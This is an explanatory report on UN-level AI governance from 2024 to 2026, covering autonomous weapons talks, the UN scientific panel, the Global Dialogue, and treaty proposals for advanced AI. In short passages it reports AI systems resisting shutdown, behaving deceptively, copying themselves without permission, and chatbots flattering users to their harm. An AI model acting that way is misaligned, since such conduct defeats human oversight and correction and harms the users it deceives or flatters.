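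Reactions to the outcome depended on what people had hoped for. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" in Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably. Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for the nuclear ban and now runs a legal advocacy group, called it a two-year delay. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted binding rules by 2026 but will leave office at the end of the year without them.

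### Has any army changed what it does?

There is no documented case of a government giving up, delaying or modifying an autonomous weapon because of the Assembly's resolutions or the Geneva talks. This is weak evidence that the resolutions and talks had no effect, since armies rarely explain why they did not buy a weapon. But the available evidence suggests that weapons are becoming more autonomous.

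Human Rights Watch (2024) found that many of the states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained on it were investing heavily in autonomous weapons for use in the air, on land and at sea. The Red Cross describes an arms race that is speeding up the development and use of these weapons. Activists quoted by the Associated Press are more cautious. They believe that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few places, but that no army has yet deployed them widely. The accounts differ partly because the Red Cross includes older systems such as missile defences, and partly because it is hard to tell from wreckage or video whether a person or a program chose the target. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but it did not establish whether the drones had killed anyone that way.

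Some armed forces have rules on human control. The US Defense Department has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012, two years before the first Geneva meeting, so the talks cannot have caused that rule. They may have encouraged other governments to write their own policies. Governments can relax these national policies, and a government under attack has strong reasons to do so, as the 2024 votes of Ukraine and its neighbours suggest.

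The talks have probably changed governments' arguments more than their weapons. Governments that opposed any new rule now usually accept in public that people must remain in control and that someone must answer for what the weapon does. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records Egypt's view in 2023 that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill. Few delegations would now argue the opposite, but governments disagree about how much control is enough and who may check it.

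### Stay in Geneva, or go to the Assembly

Supporters of a treaty can wait for Geneva until 2028, or ask the Assembly for a mandate to negotiate without the opponents' consent.

The case for Geneva starts from the fact that autonomy is mostly software, and no inspector could verify what a drone's program will do in battle without access that armies would refuse. A rule would therefore have to work the way most laws of war do, through military manuals, training, procurement tests and courts martial. Armies are more likely to adopt such a rule if their own lawyers and officers help write it. They also have some interest in having one, since commanders do not want weapons that attack the wrong side. A modest standard that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all taught their officers could prevent more harm than a strict ban that none of them joined. The parties already have an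 agreed text to start from.

The weakness of this case is Russia's position. If in 2028 Russia still sees no need for new restrictions, a consensus process will produce either nothing or a restatement of existing law. Supporters would have spent two more years on a process that began in 2014, while the weapons became cheaper and more common. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations in November. The United States and Israel also opposed a binding result, so Russia's agreement alone might not be enough.

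Those who prefer the Assembly point out that no state has a veto there. They argue that its negotiators could write rules that the Geneva talks never will, such as a flat ban on weapons that target people, and could include countries outside the Geneva convention, some of which may be more likely to be attacked with these weapons than to own them. Supporters do not expect Russia to join at once, but they hope a ban would influence outsiders over time, as the landmine ban did. The 163 votes also look promising, since they are far more than the 113 that launched the nuclear ban talks.

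But those 163 states did not vote to negotiate outside Geneva. Only a little over 70 states have declared themselves ready to negotiate, and the 42 in Brazil's original statement offered to do so within the convention. To match the majority that launched the nuclear ban talks, sponsors would have to win over about 40 more governments while the United States and Russia lobbied against them. Britain values the Geneva convention and would be hard to persuade. The comparison with landmines is also limited, because a buried mine is evidence that someone broke the rule, while a drone leaves little evidence that it operated autonomously.

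Rauf expects the decision to depend on whether the next two years in Geneva produce anything and, if they do not, whether the majority is willing to act. Supporters could prepare now by having the Assembly resolve in 2027 to convene a negotiating conference in 2029 unless Geneva had agreed on a binding protocol by then. This would give opponents a reason to compromise, provided they would dislike an Assembly treaty more than a weak one from Geneva. Russia might, since it has warned that other forums would be counterproductive. The United States may care less, because it has stayed outside the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons without much difficulty.

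An Assembly treaty on autonomous weapons could include at least some of the countries that make them. The hardware is cheap and dozens of states can build it, so a treaty with Brazil, South Korea and much of western Europe would cover a real part of the industry even without the great powers. The leading developers of advanced AI, however, are in two countries, and an Assembly treaty that neither joined would cover hardly any of them. In 2025, one of the two voted against the autonomous weapons resolution and the other abstained.

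## The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

The General Assembly initially agreed far more on civilian AI than it did in its votes on autonomous weapons. The United States sponsored the first resolution in March 2024, China sponsored another that July, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, again without a vote.

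The agreement broke down in 2026. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February, and in November 57 governments opposed a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. The panel and the Dialogue have gone ahead anyway. Governments now have a common report and a regular meeting to discuss it, but there is little sign so far that either has changed how states or companies develop AI.

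| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Adopted without a vote |
| July 2024 | Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build AI capacity | Adopted without a vote |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact, which promised the panel and the Dialogue | Adopted without a vote |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, which created them | Adopted without a vote |
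| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstaining |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance, in committee | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstaining |

### The American and Chinese resolutions

When the United States introduced its resolution, its representative said that the international community must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. American diplomats had discussed the wording with more than 120 countries. IISD's *UNGA steers use of safe, secure, trustworthy AI for sustainable development* reports that the resolution encourages governments to develop their own rules for AI. The resolution's strongest passage calls on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with international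 human rights law, but does not identify those systems.

China's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), attracted more than 140 co-sponsors, according to China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). It is about helping countries acquire the infrastructure, skills and institutions they need to develop and use AI. Governments encouraged richer countries to offer training, joint laboratories and transfers of technology "on mutually agreed terms", so no country has to transfer anything it would rather keep.

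The same text calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". China probably had American limits on chip exports in mind, although the resolution does not mention them. The United States could accept the phrase because it created no duty to lift those limits. Each government could easily support the other's resolution, since neither text required them to change anything. The American text put more weight on safety and human rights, and the Chinese text put more on access. The same difference came up again two years later in Geneva.

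In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging declaration on international cooperation, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact that day, but the Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it. In the Compact, governments decided to establish a scientific panel on AI and start a dialogue on how to govern it, but left the details for later. Spain and Costa Rica then led eleven months of talks on how the two bodies would work.

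### What resolution 79/325 allows and excludes

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, gives the scientific panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may also publish briefs on particular subjects when they think it necessary. The panel can therefore publish evidence that a safeguard does not work, but it is not supposed to tell governments to require a different one.

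The panel has no right to obtain information. It works from existing research, so it cannot see a developer's unpublished safety tests unless the developer shares them. Its mandate also excludes AI for military purposes. That boundary is hard to draw for general-purpose models, because a model that helps a company find flaws in its software could also help an army attack a power grid. The panel can study what such a model can do, but not how armed forces use it.

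Governments must approve the climate panel's summaries but not the AI panel's reports. The AI panel can therefore work faster and does not have to soften its findings to satisfy a government. But its findings are easier to ignore because no government has endorsed them.

The Secretary-General recommends the panel's members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgement. UN staff cannot serve, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and China together can supply at most four of the 40 members, despite their lead in AI.

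The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss subjects including safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and ways to make national rules compatible. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary. Governments did not have to agree on a text at the first Dialogue. For the second, the Co-Chairs must consult governments and try to reach agreement on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance".

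The UN Secretariat must support both bodies "within existing resources", so the resolution provides no new money. Donors may contribute voluntarily if they do so publicly. When the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 82nd session, which starts in September 2027, it may decide whether to continue the arrangement.

These limits helped to make consensus possible. At the adoption on 26 August 2025, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but still wanted strong support for capacity-building. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence. The United States could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution but let it pass without one. According to the UN press release, it did demand a vote that day on a resolution about cooperation with a group of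 former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it.

### A recorded vote on the members

The panel attracted more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026). The Secretary-General submitted his list of 40 nominees in February 2026, and the United States asked for a recorded vote on it. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 member states did not vote.

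The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", but did not criticise any of the candidates. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Neither body can regulate anything, so that objection does not fit the mandate well. The American concern makes more sense as a fear of what might come later, since the climate panel's founding resolution already mentioned a possible convention.

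Ukraine abstained for a different reason. It supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a managing role at a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject only that expert.

Close American allies supported the panel despite US opposition. According to the UN record of the meeting, Cyprus welcomed it on behalf of the EU and other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea. The United Kingdom also supported the panel but asked its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" of the panel's work. Mexico and the Group of 77 regretted that a vote had been held.

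The vote showed that the United States could no longer stop a UN body on AI from starting work, because it could have blocked the list only if approval had required consensus, and it did not have the votes to defeat it. The vote did not change the panel's powers.

### What the panel found

The panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as Co-Chairs. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, less than five months after the appointments. The UN's climate panel took about two years to publish its first report.

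The panel organised its findings into seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights and child safety. Its central argument is that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but if they wait until the evidence is conclusive, it may be too late to act.

Several findings support that argument. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling those agents lag behind. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times longer between annual reports. The panel also linked chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users with severe harm to some users' mental health.

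The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control and noted that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. In the UN (2026) press release, Bengio cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and said that science could not rule out catastrophic harm, either from AI itself or from malicious users. This statement includes no probability, so governments could accept it and still disagree about how much to spend on precautions.

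The panel also reported that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. These shares differ a little from Epoch AI's because they leave out smaller systems. The panel concluded that countries fall behind mainly because they lack the capacity to influence how AI develops, and that access to finished products does not solve this. Developing countries had been making that argument in the Assembly since 2024 and could now cite independent scientists to support it.

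The panel published a further brief in September 2026, on the loss of human control over AI. This subject was not among the three planned briefs that Tanner and colleagues had listed in August, which were to cover the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures. Its addition suggests that the members are using their freedom to decide what is urgent.

The Co-Chairs made no policy recommendations in July, arguing that recommendations would politicise the panel's work. The mandate left them little choice. Avoiding recommendations protects the panel from the charge that it wants to regulate, but it also leaves governments free to accept the evidence and do nothing. Tanner and colleagues also cite an article in which Tucker, Dignum and three co-authors argue that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence. Publishing the procedures the United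 Kingdom asked for would be one way to answer that criticism.

### Who has used the report

The main users of the panel's first report so far are the UN, diplomats and researchers. Secretary-General António Guterres urged all leaders to act on it, and the panel presented it to governments in Geneva five days after publication. The European Commission's representative there emphasised the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), within a week.

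In July the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, held a private discussion of the summer's AI meetings. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants thought the report had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. That is a change of emphasis for the UN, whose AI resolutions had mostly been about development.

No government is known to have based a law, licensing decision or safety test on the panel's findings, though only five months have passed. The panel also competes with the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs and which more than thirty governments have supported since 2023. Participants in the Brookings discussion saw much the same risks in both reports, including biological threats, job disruption and weak testing before release. A regulator who had read the older report would have learned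 little about safety from the new one. The UN panel's advantages are its wider membership and its appointment by the Assembly, which may matter more to governments that had no part in the earlier project.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Attendance counts range from 2,200 to more than 4,200. In their official summary, which appears in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, Co-Chairs Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia reported more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. At least 30 UN members therefore sent no delegation, although every member had the right to attend.

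The Co-Chairs held six months of consultations to prepare for the meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building as their top priority, while most other groups put safety first. Submissions were voluntary, so the ranking is not a representative survey of opinion. Still, it suggests that a process in which governments decide will tend to favour access to AI over limits on it.

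The United States took part at working level, through Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, even though it had called the Dialogue an overreach five months earlier. Strickland spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. By taking part, the United States could influence the discussion without accepting that the UN should have a role in governing AI.

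Guterres named four priorities for the Dialogue, which IISD lists as safety, red lines (uses or types of AI that governments would rule out), capacity and transparency. He also proposed a pledge on child safety, asked for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030, and repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which fall outside the Dialogue's mandate.

### What the Co-Chairs called convergence

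López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. It describes four areas of emerging agreement, as set out in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Differences in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
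- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout an AI system's life.
- Governing AI takes cooperation among governments, companies and other institutions, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

Few governments would dispute any of this, and the Assembly had already adopted most of it in its 2024 resolutions. Only the last point concerns a current disagreement, since the United States doubts that the UN should have this role. The Co-Chairs wrote the summary themselves and governments did not adopt it, so a government that dislikes a passage can say that it never agreed to it.

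Child protection seems to be the subject on which governments are most likely to act together. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as standing out among the recurring themes. The G7, a group of rich democracies, had agreed on measures against AI-generated child abuse material three weeks before. No government expects to lose an economic or military advantage by cooperating to protect children.

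The list of convergences did not include red lines, although Guterres had called for them. Civil society groups had asked the Co-Chairs to include bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, the use of AI for lethal force, and AI that worsens chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. They based the request partly on the American-led resolution of 2024. Some of these bans would restrict tools that governments use, and the ban on lethal force falls under the military subjects that the Assembly had excluded.

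### The split over human rights language

EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, compares the statements that delegations submitted in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI "grounded in international human rights law". The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did a group of states that promotes cooperation on AI capacity. The scholars conclude that a global approach based on human rights divides governments.

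The division is only partly between democracies and authoritarian governments. Japan's and Turkey's statements also left out human rights. Uruguay, which mentioned them in its own statement, had spoken for the Group of 77 at the February vote on the panel. A bloc of more than 130 countries tends to say only what all its members support, and they agree more about access to technology than about rights.

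The omissions are also weak evidence of what governments will accept in a formal text. China's 2024 resolution and the Russian draft of November 2026 both mention human rights several times. The more important disagreement is about what the words would require. A resolution can call for "respect for human rights" without anyone checking compliance, but campaigners want a duty to assess each system's effect on human rights before using it, which would constrain police forces and security services. The Dialogue did not attempt to settle this disagreement.

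It also left open who should deal with the most dangerous systems. The legal scholars found that delegations often asked for coordination but said very little about which forum could keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. They consider universal access to AI the theme most likely to produce commitments, because it fits the UN's development work. Several participants in the Brookings discussion saw the meeting as the first real opportunity for governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America to influence the rules on AI, while others thought it had stayed abstract.

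### The plan for New York

The panel will present its first full annual report at the second Dialogue, which will take place on 3 and 4 May 2027 alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the Assembly's president appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as Co-Chairs, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

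Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors because they have to find common understandings that governments will accept. Resolution 79/325 does not provide for a vote if the consultations fail. The usual practice would be consensus, which would let the United States, China or Russia object to any sentence. The Center on International Cooperation describes the difficulty as inherent in a universal forum, because every country's participation gives the process its legitimacy but also makes agreement on substance harder.

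Even a successful text would only be an input to the review of the Global Digital Compact, and governments could then adopt it, change it or leave it out. A third Dialogue is also uncertain. Resolution 79/325 describes an annual meeting but sets the location only for 2026 and 2027, and participants in the Brookings discussion understood the current mandate to cover just one more session. The panel members' terms, by contrast, run until February 2029.

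Guterres's departure at the end of the year adds to the uncertainty, because he has been the most prominent supporter of both bodies.

### The Russian draft of November 2026

Russia introduced a draft resolution on AI in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea as co-sponsors. The 13-paragraph draft covers only non-military AI and would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on the subject. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a Russian legal news report, describes the draft's purpose as supporting the work of the panel and the Dialogue. According to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), the draft also calls on states to respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system. It would not start negotiations or create a new body.

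The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian media give 42, a difference that does not affect the result. The Russian reports date the vote to 25 November, although it was still the evening of 24 November in New York when the first of them appeared. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

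Supporters of Russia's draft resolution on AI included Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar, according to Govorit Moskva's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял российский проект резолюции по искусственному интеллекту*. Opponents included the United States, the EU countries, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay.

Most of the opponents' objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy, probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote showed a lack of consensus. Mexico voted in favour but partly shared the concern about procedure,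 and asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue.

The United States objected that the draft favoured some technologies and approaches over others. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money that poorer countries would need to participate meaningfully in the New York Dialogue.

Russia, which proposed the draft resolution, denied that it would duplicate existing processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay important decisions, and said the draft's supporters wanted to build a digital future without "dictates" from a few countries and corporations. Aleshin (2026) reports in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* that the sponsors did not want AI to become a monopoly of chosen states or companies. Cuba, which also supported the draft,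 said that developing countries needed a real role in creating, using and regulating AI.

The procedural objections deserve to be taken fairly seriously. The text seems to repeat much that the opponents had accepted in 2024 and 2025, including the limit to civilian uses and the language on human rights, so the wording alone gave them little reason to vote no. But whoever drafts an Assembly resolution chooses what it emphasises and is well placed to propose the next one. Russia's modest cybercrime resolution of 2018 led within about a year to a treaty mandate, which passed by almost the same vote as in November, and Western governments had good reason to remember this. Three of Russia's four co-sponsors (Belarus, Nicaragua and North Korea) had also sided with it against the Pact for the Future in 2024.

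Chumakov's complaint has some basis too. No one, including Western governments, offered the committee a competing text that won consensus, and a government that objects only to procedure does not have to explain what it would accept. The vote also shows that Russia's view of the issue as a contest between a few rich countries and everyone else appeals to large developing countries that have their own disagreements with Russia.

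The EU and its partners had welcomed both the panel and the Dialogue, and only the United States and Paraguay opposed the panel in February, so the result should not be read as 57 votes against them. The 79 votes came from well under half of the UN's members and were 38 fewer than the panel received, so they do not show that Russia leads a majority on AI.

### What the panel and the Dialogue have changed

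The clearest gain is shared knowledge. Forty panel members from every region, with no government editing their text, agreed on an account of AI that includes the possibility of catastrophic harm. They gathered only existing research, so specialists learned little. But diplomats from countries with few AI researchers now have a free summary that does not come from a company or a rival power. The value of this shared account will depend on whether the full 2027 report is more specific than the preliminary one.

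AI has also moved up the Assembly's agenda. At the annual debate of world leaders in September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI, more than spoke about climate change or human rights. Only five had done so four years earlier, according to the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, quoted in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The new bodies can account for only a little of this increase, because ChatGPT did not exist during the 2022 debate and leaders would have started talking about AI anyway. But the panel published its report and the Dialogue took place in July, so they may have influenced what leaders said in September, when many described AI as a question of governance.

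Developing countries care most about capacity, and the Assembly has delivered least on it. Its resolutions encourage rich countries and companies to help but don't require them to, and resolution 79/325 set aside no funds. Zambia's abstention shows that even travel to the meetings is a problem for some governments. Other institutions may do more. In July the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched a commission that does not depend on the Dialogue. It brings heads of state together with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

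Governments made their most important AI decisions of the summer outside the panel and the Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues describe a US order of 2 June under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, a step at odds with the panel's warning that safeguards were falling behind. In Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

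The developers of the most capable models also have no new obligations, though they could choose to give the panel unpublished results before its 2027 report. That would be a small change, but the first in how companies act, and governments could ask for it without a treaty.

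## Proposals for a treaty on advanced AI and where the leading powers stand

The UN's scientific panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, and the Global Dialogue cannot make rules. Proposals for binding rules on the most capable AI have therefore come from others, including experts advising former Assembly presidents, a group of scientists and Nobel laureates, and more than 20 governments. None had led to a negotiating mandate by early December 2026.

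The United States rejects global governance of AI. China wants the UN at the centre of it but has not offered to let outsiders inspect Chinese developers. The heads of two leading American companies have asked for more international oversight than either government has offered to accept.

### A special session on artificial general intelligence

The most detailed plan for the Assembly itself dates from 2025. The Council of Presidents, an informal group of former Assembly presidents, had asked a panel of experts to consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Jerome Glenn, a futures researcher, chaired the panel. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, they urged the Assembly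 to hold a special session, which would consider four steps:

- a global observatory to follow progress towards AGI and give governments early warning
- an international system of best practices and certificates for secure and trustworthy AGI
- a framework convention under which controls would tighten as the risk rose, from common standards to licensing, joint research facilities and red lines
- a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)

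The observatory now looks the least necessary of the four, since the scientific panel already reports on the state of AI. It would add something new only if developers chose to tell it about unreleased models. Certification could achieve more without a treaty. If enough governments bought only certified systems, an American company would have a reason to submit its models whether or not the US government approved. But nobody yet has tests that reliably show a very capable model to be safe, so an early certificate might reassure buyers more than it should. The convention would follow the approach used for climate change, including its slow pace.

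The Assembly had not called a special session on AGI by early December 2026, but the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November. Few governments would object to the summit's main message, which the Finnish transport ministry summed up as human-centred, well-governed AI with more evenly shared benefits, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

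In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They included ten Nobel laureates and senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the scientific panel, announced the appeal during the Assembly's opening week. The signatories warned in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* that some systems had already behaved deceptively while gaining more autonomy. Their examples of possible red lines included AI control of nuclear launches and systems that copy themselves without permission.

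A red line is easier to explain than a cap on computing power, and governments can agree on one without settling how capable AI should become. A red line is harder to apply when it forbids a property of a model. An inspector can check who is authorised to launch a missile, but the inspector's finding on whether a model would copy itself may depend on the test used.

Governments have not met the deadline, and with less than four weeks left they had no negotiation under way that could meet it. The appeal gave them fifteen months, about as long as the climate convention took to negotiate with a mandate and a committee already in place. The nearest result so far is a declaration made in Paris on 9 November 2026. Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, reports that governments, researchers and leading AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to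 share warnings of serious incidents. The declaration does not prohibit any system.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

The appeal with the most government backers came out on 21 September 2026, just before the Assembly's annual debate. The version on the Finnish president's website, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, and the statement remains open to others.

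The leaders want companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They want UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

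*Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this as a call for binding safety measures. That reading is generous, because the text does not mention a treaty and agreeing to "explore" something does not commit anyone to create it. Even so, the proposal to meet when a capability threshold is crossed is more specific than anything the Dialogue has produced. Carrying it out would require someone to define the thresholds and someone with enough access to notice when a model had passed one.

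Which governments signed the call matters more than how many did. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council had signed when the Finnish president published it. Britain prefers to work through the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027, and France brought the subject to the Security Council. The signatories did include the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, and the United Arab Emirates, which is building very large AI data centres. Both governments have leverage over AI developers, but signing the call did not require them to use it.

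### Starting with the United States and China

Another approach is for the two governments with authority over most leading developers to negotiate first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, published a draft agreement of this kind in November 2025.

Under MIRI's draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 computing operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside estimates attribute to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The parties would monitor smaller runs, down to 10^22 operations, and track any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI applications. The draft allows parties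 to act against outsiders who continued the banned work, using force as a last resort.

The draft requires no action by the General Assembly at the start, and it would cover most of the world's computing power as soon as two governments accepted it. But every other country would join on terms it had not written, under an agreement that also included a claimed right to coerce it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a partial precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in 1967, and countries without nuclear weapons then won additions, including the promise of disarmament talks. The Assembly commended the text in 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. China and France, which already had the bomb, did not join until 1992. MIRI's draft would be harder to agree on because it would require both leading powers to stop doing something they consider vital to their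 future, whereas the 1968 treaty let the two superpowers keep their weapons. MIRI acknowledges that the political will does not exist.

The proposals would run into outsiders at different points:

| Proposal | What it needs from the Assembly | Where an outsider could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Special session on AGI | A request from a majority of UN members | Nowhere, though it could stay away or block consensus on a final declaration |
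| Observatory | A resolution and a budget | Information: governments and developers could withhold unpublished results |
| Certification | Endorsement of common standards | Testing: developers could decline to submit models unless buyers or regulators insisted |
| Framework convention | A mandate and a negotiating committee | Ratification, or entry into force if the text required particular states to join |
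| AGI agency | A study, then negotiations on a founding treaty | Inspection: the agency could enter only countries that had agreed to it |
| Red lines | Nothing specific, though it could adopt them | The agreement itself if sponsors wanted consensus, otherwise ratification |
| Leaders' institution | A decision by member states to create it | Verification, which needs access to models and data centres |
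| US–China agreement first | Nothing at first, later perhaps an endorsement | The opening talks, since either government could decline |

### What the United States rejects

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, which he now calls "super intelligence". *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he promised not to "stifle growth" of a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. He conceded that "we have to be careful". *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres had called for "responsible pacing" and additional safeguards less than an hour earlier.

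Trump was restating a settled policy. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told an AI summit in New Delhi in February that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Kratsios said that central control and bureaucracy would slow adoption, that rules focused on speculative risks would entrench the leading companies, and that governments could impose tyrannical control in the name of safety. He also accused the UN's Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear".

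*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds a strategic motive for the US position. The US administration wants other countries to build on American chips, models and standards, which would make American practice the world's default without a treaty. The administration also thinks China has too much influence in international bodies.

The United States objects partly to the UN and partly to international limits anywhere. It could pursue rules with a smaller group of allies, but in 2025 it declined to sign even a non-binding declaration at an AI summit in Paris, outside the UN. Kratsios told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that worries about losing control of AI were no reason "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

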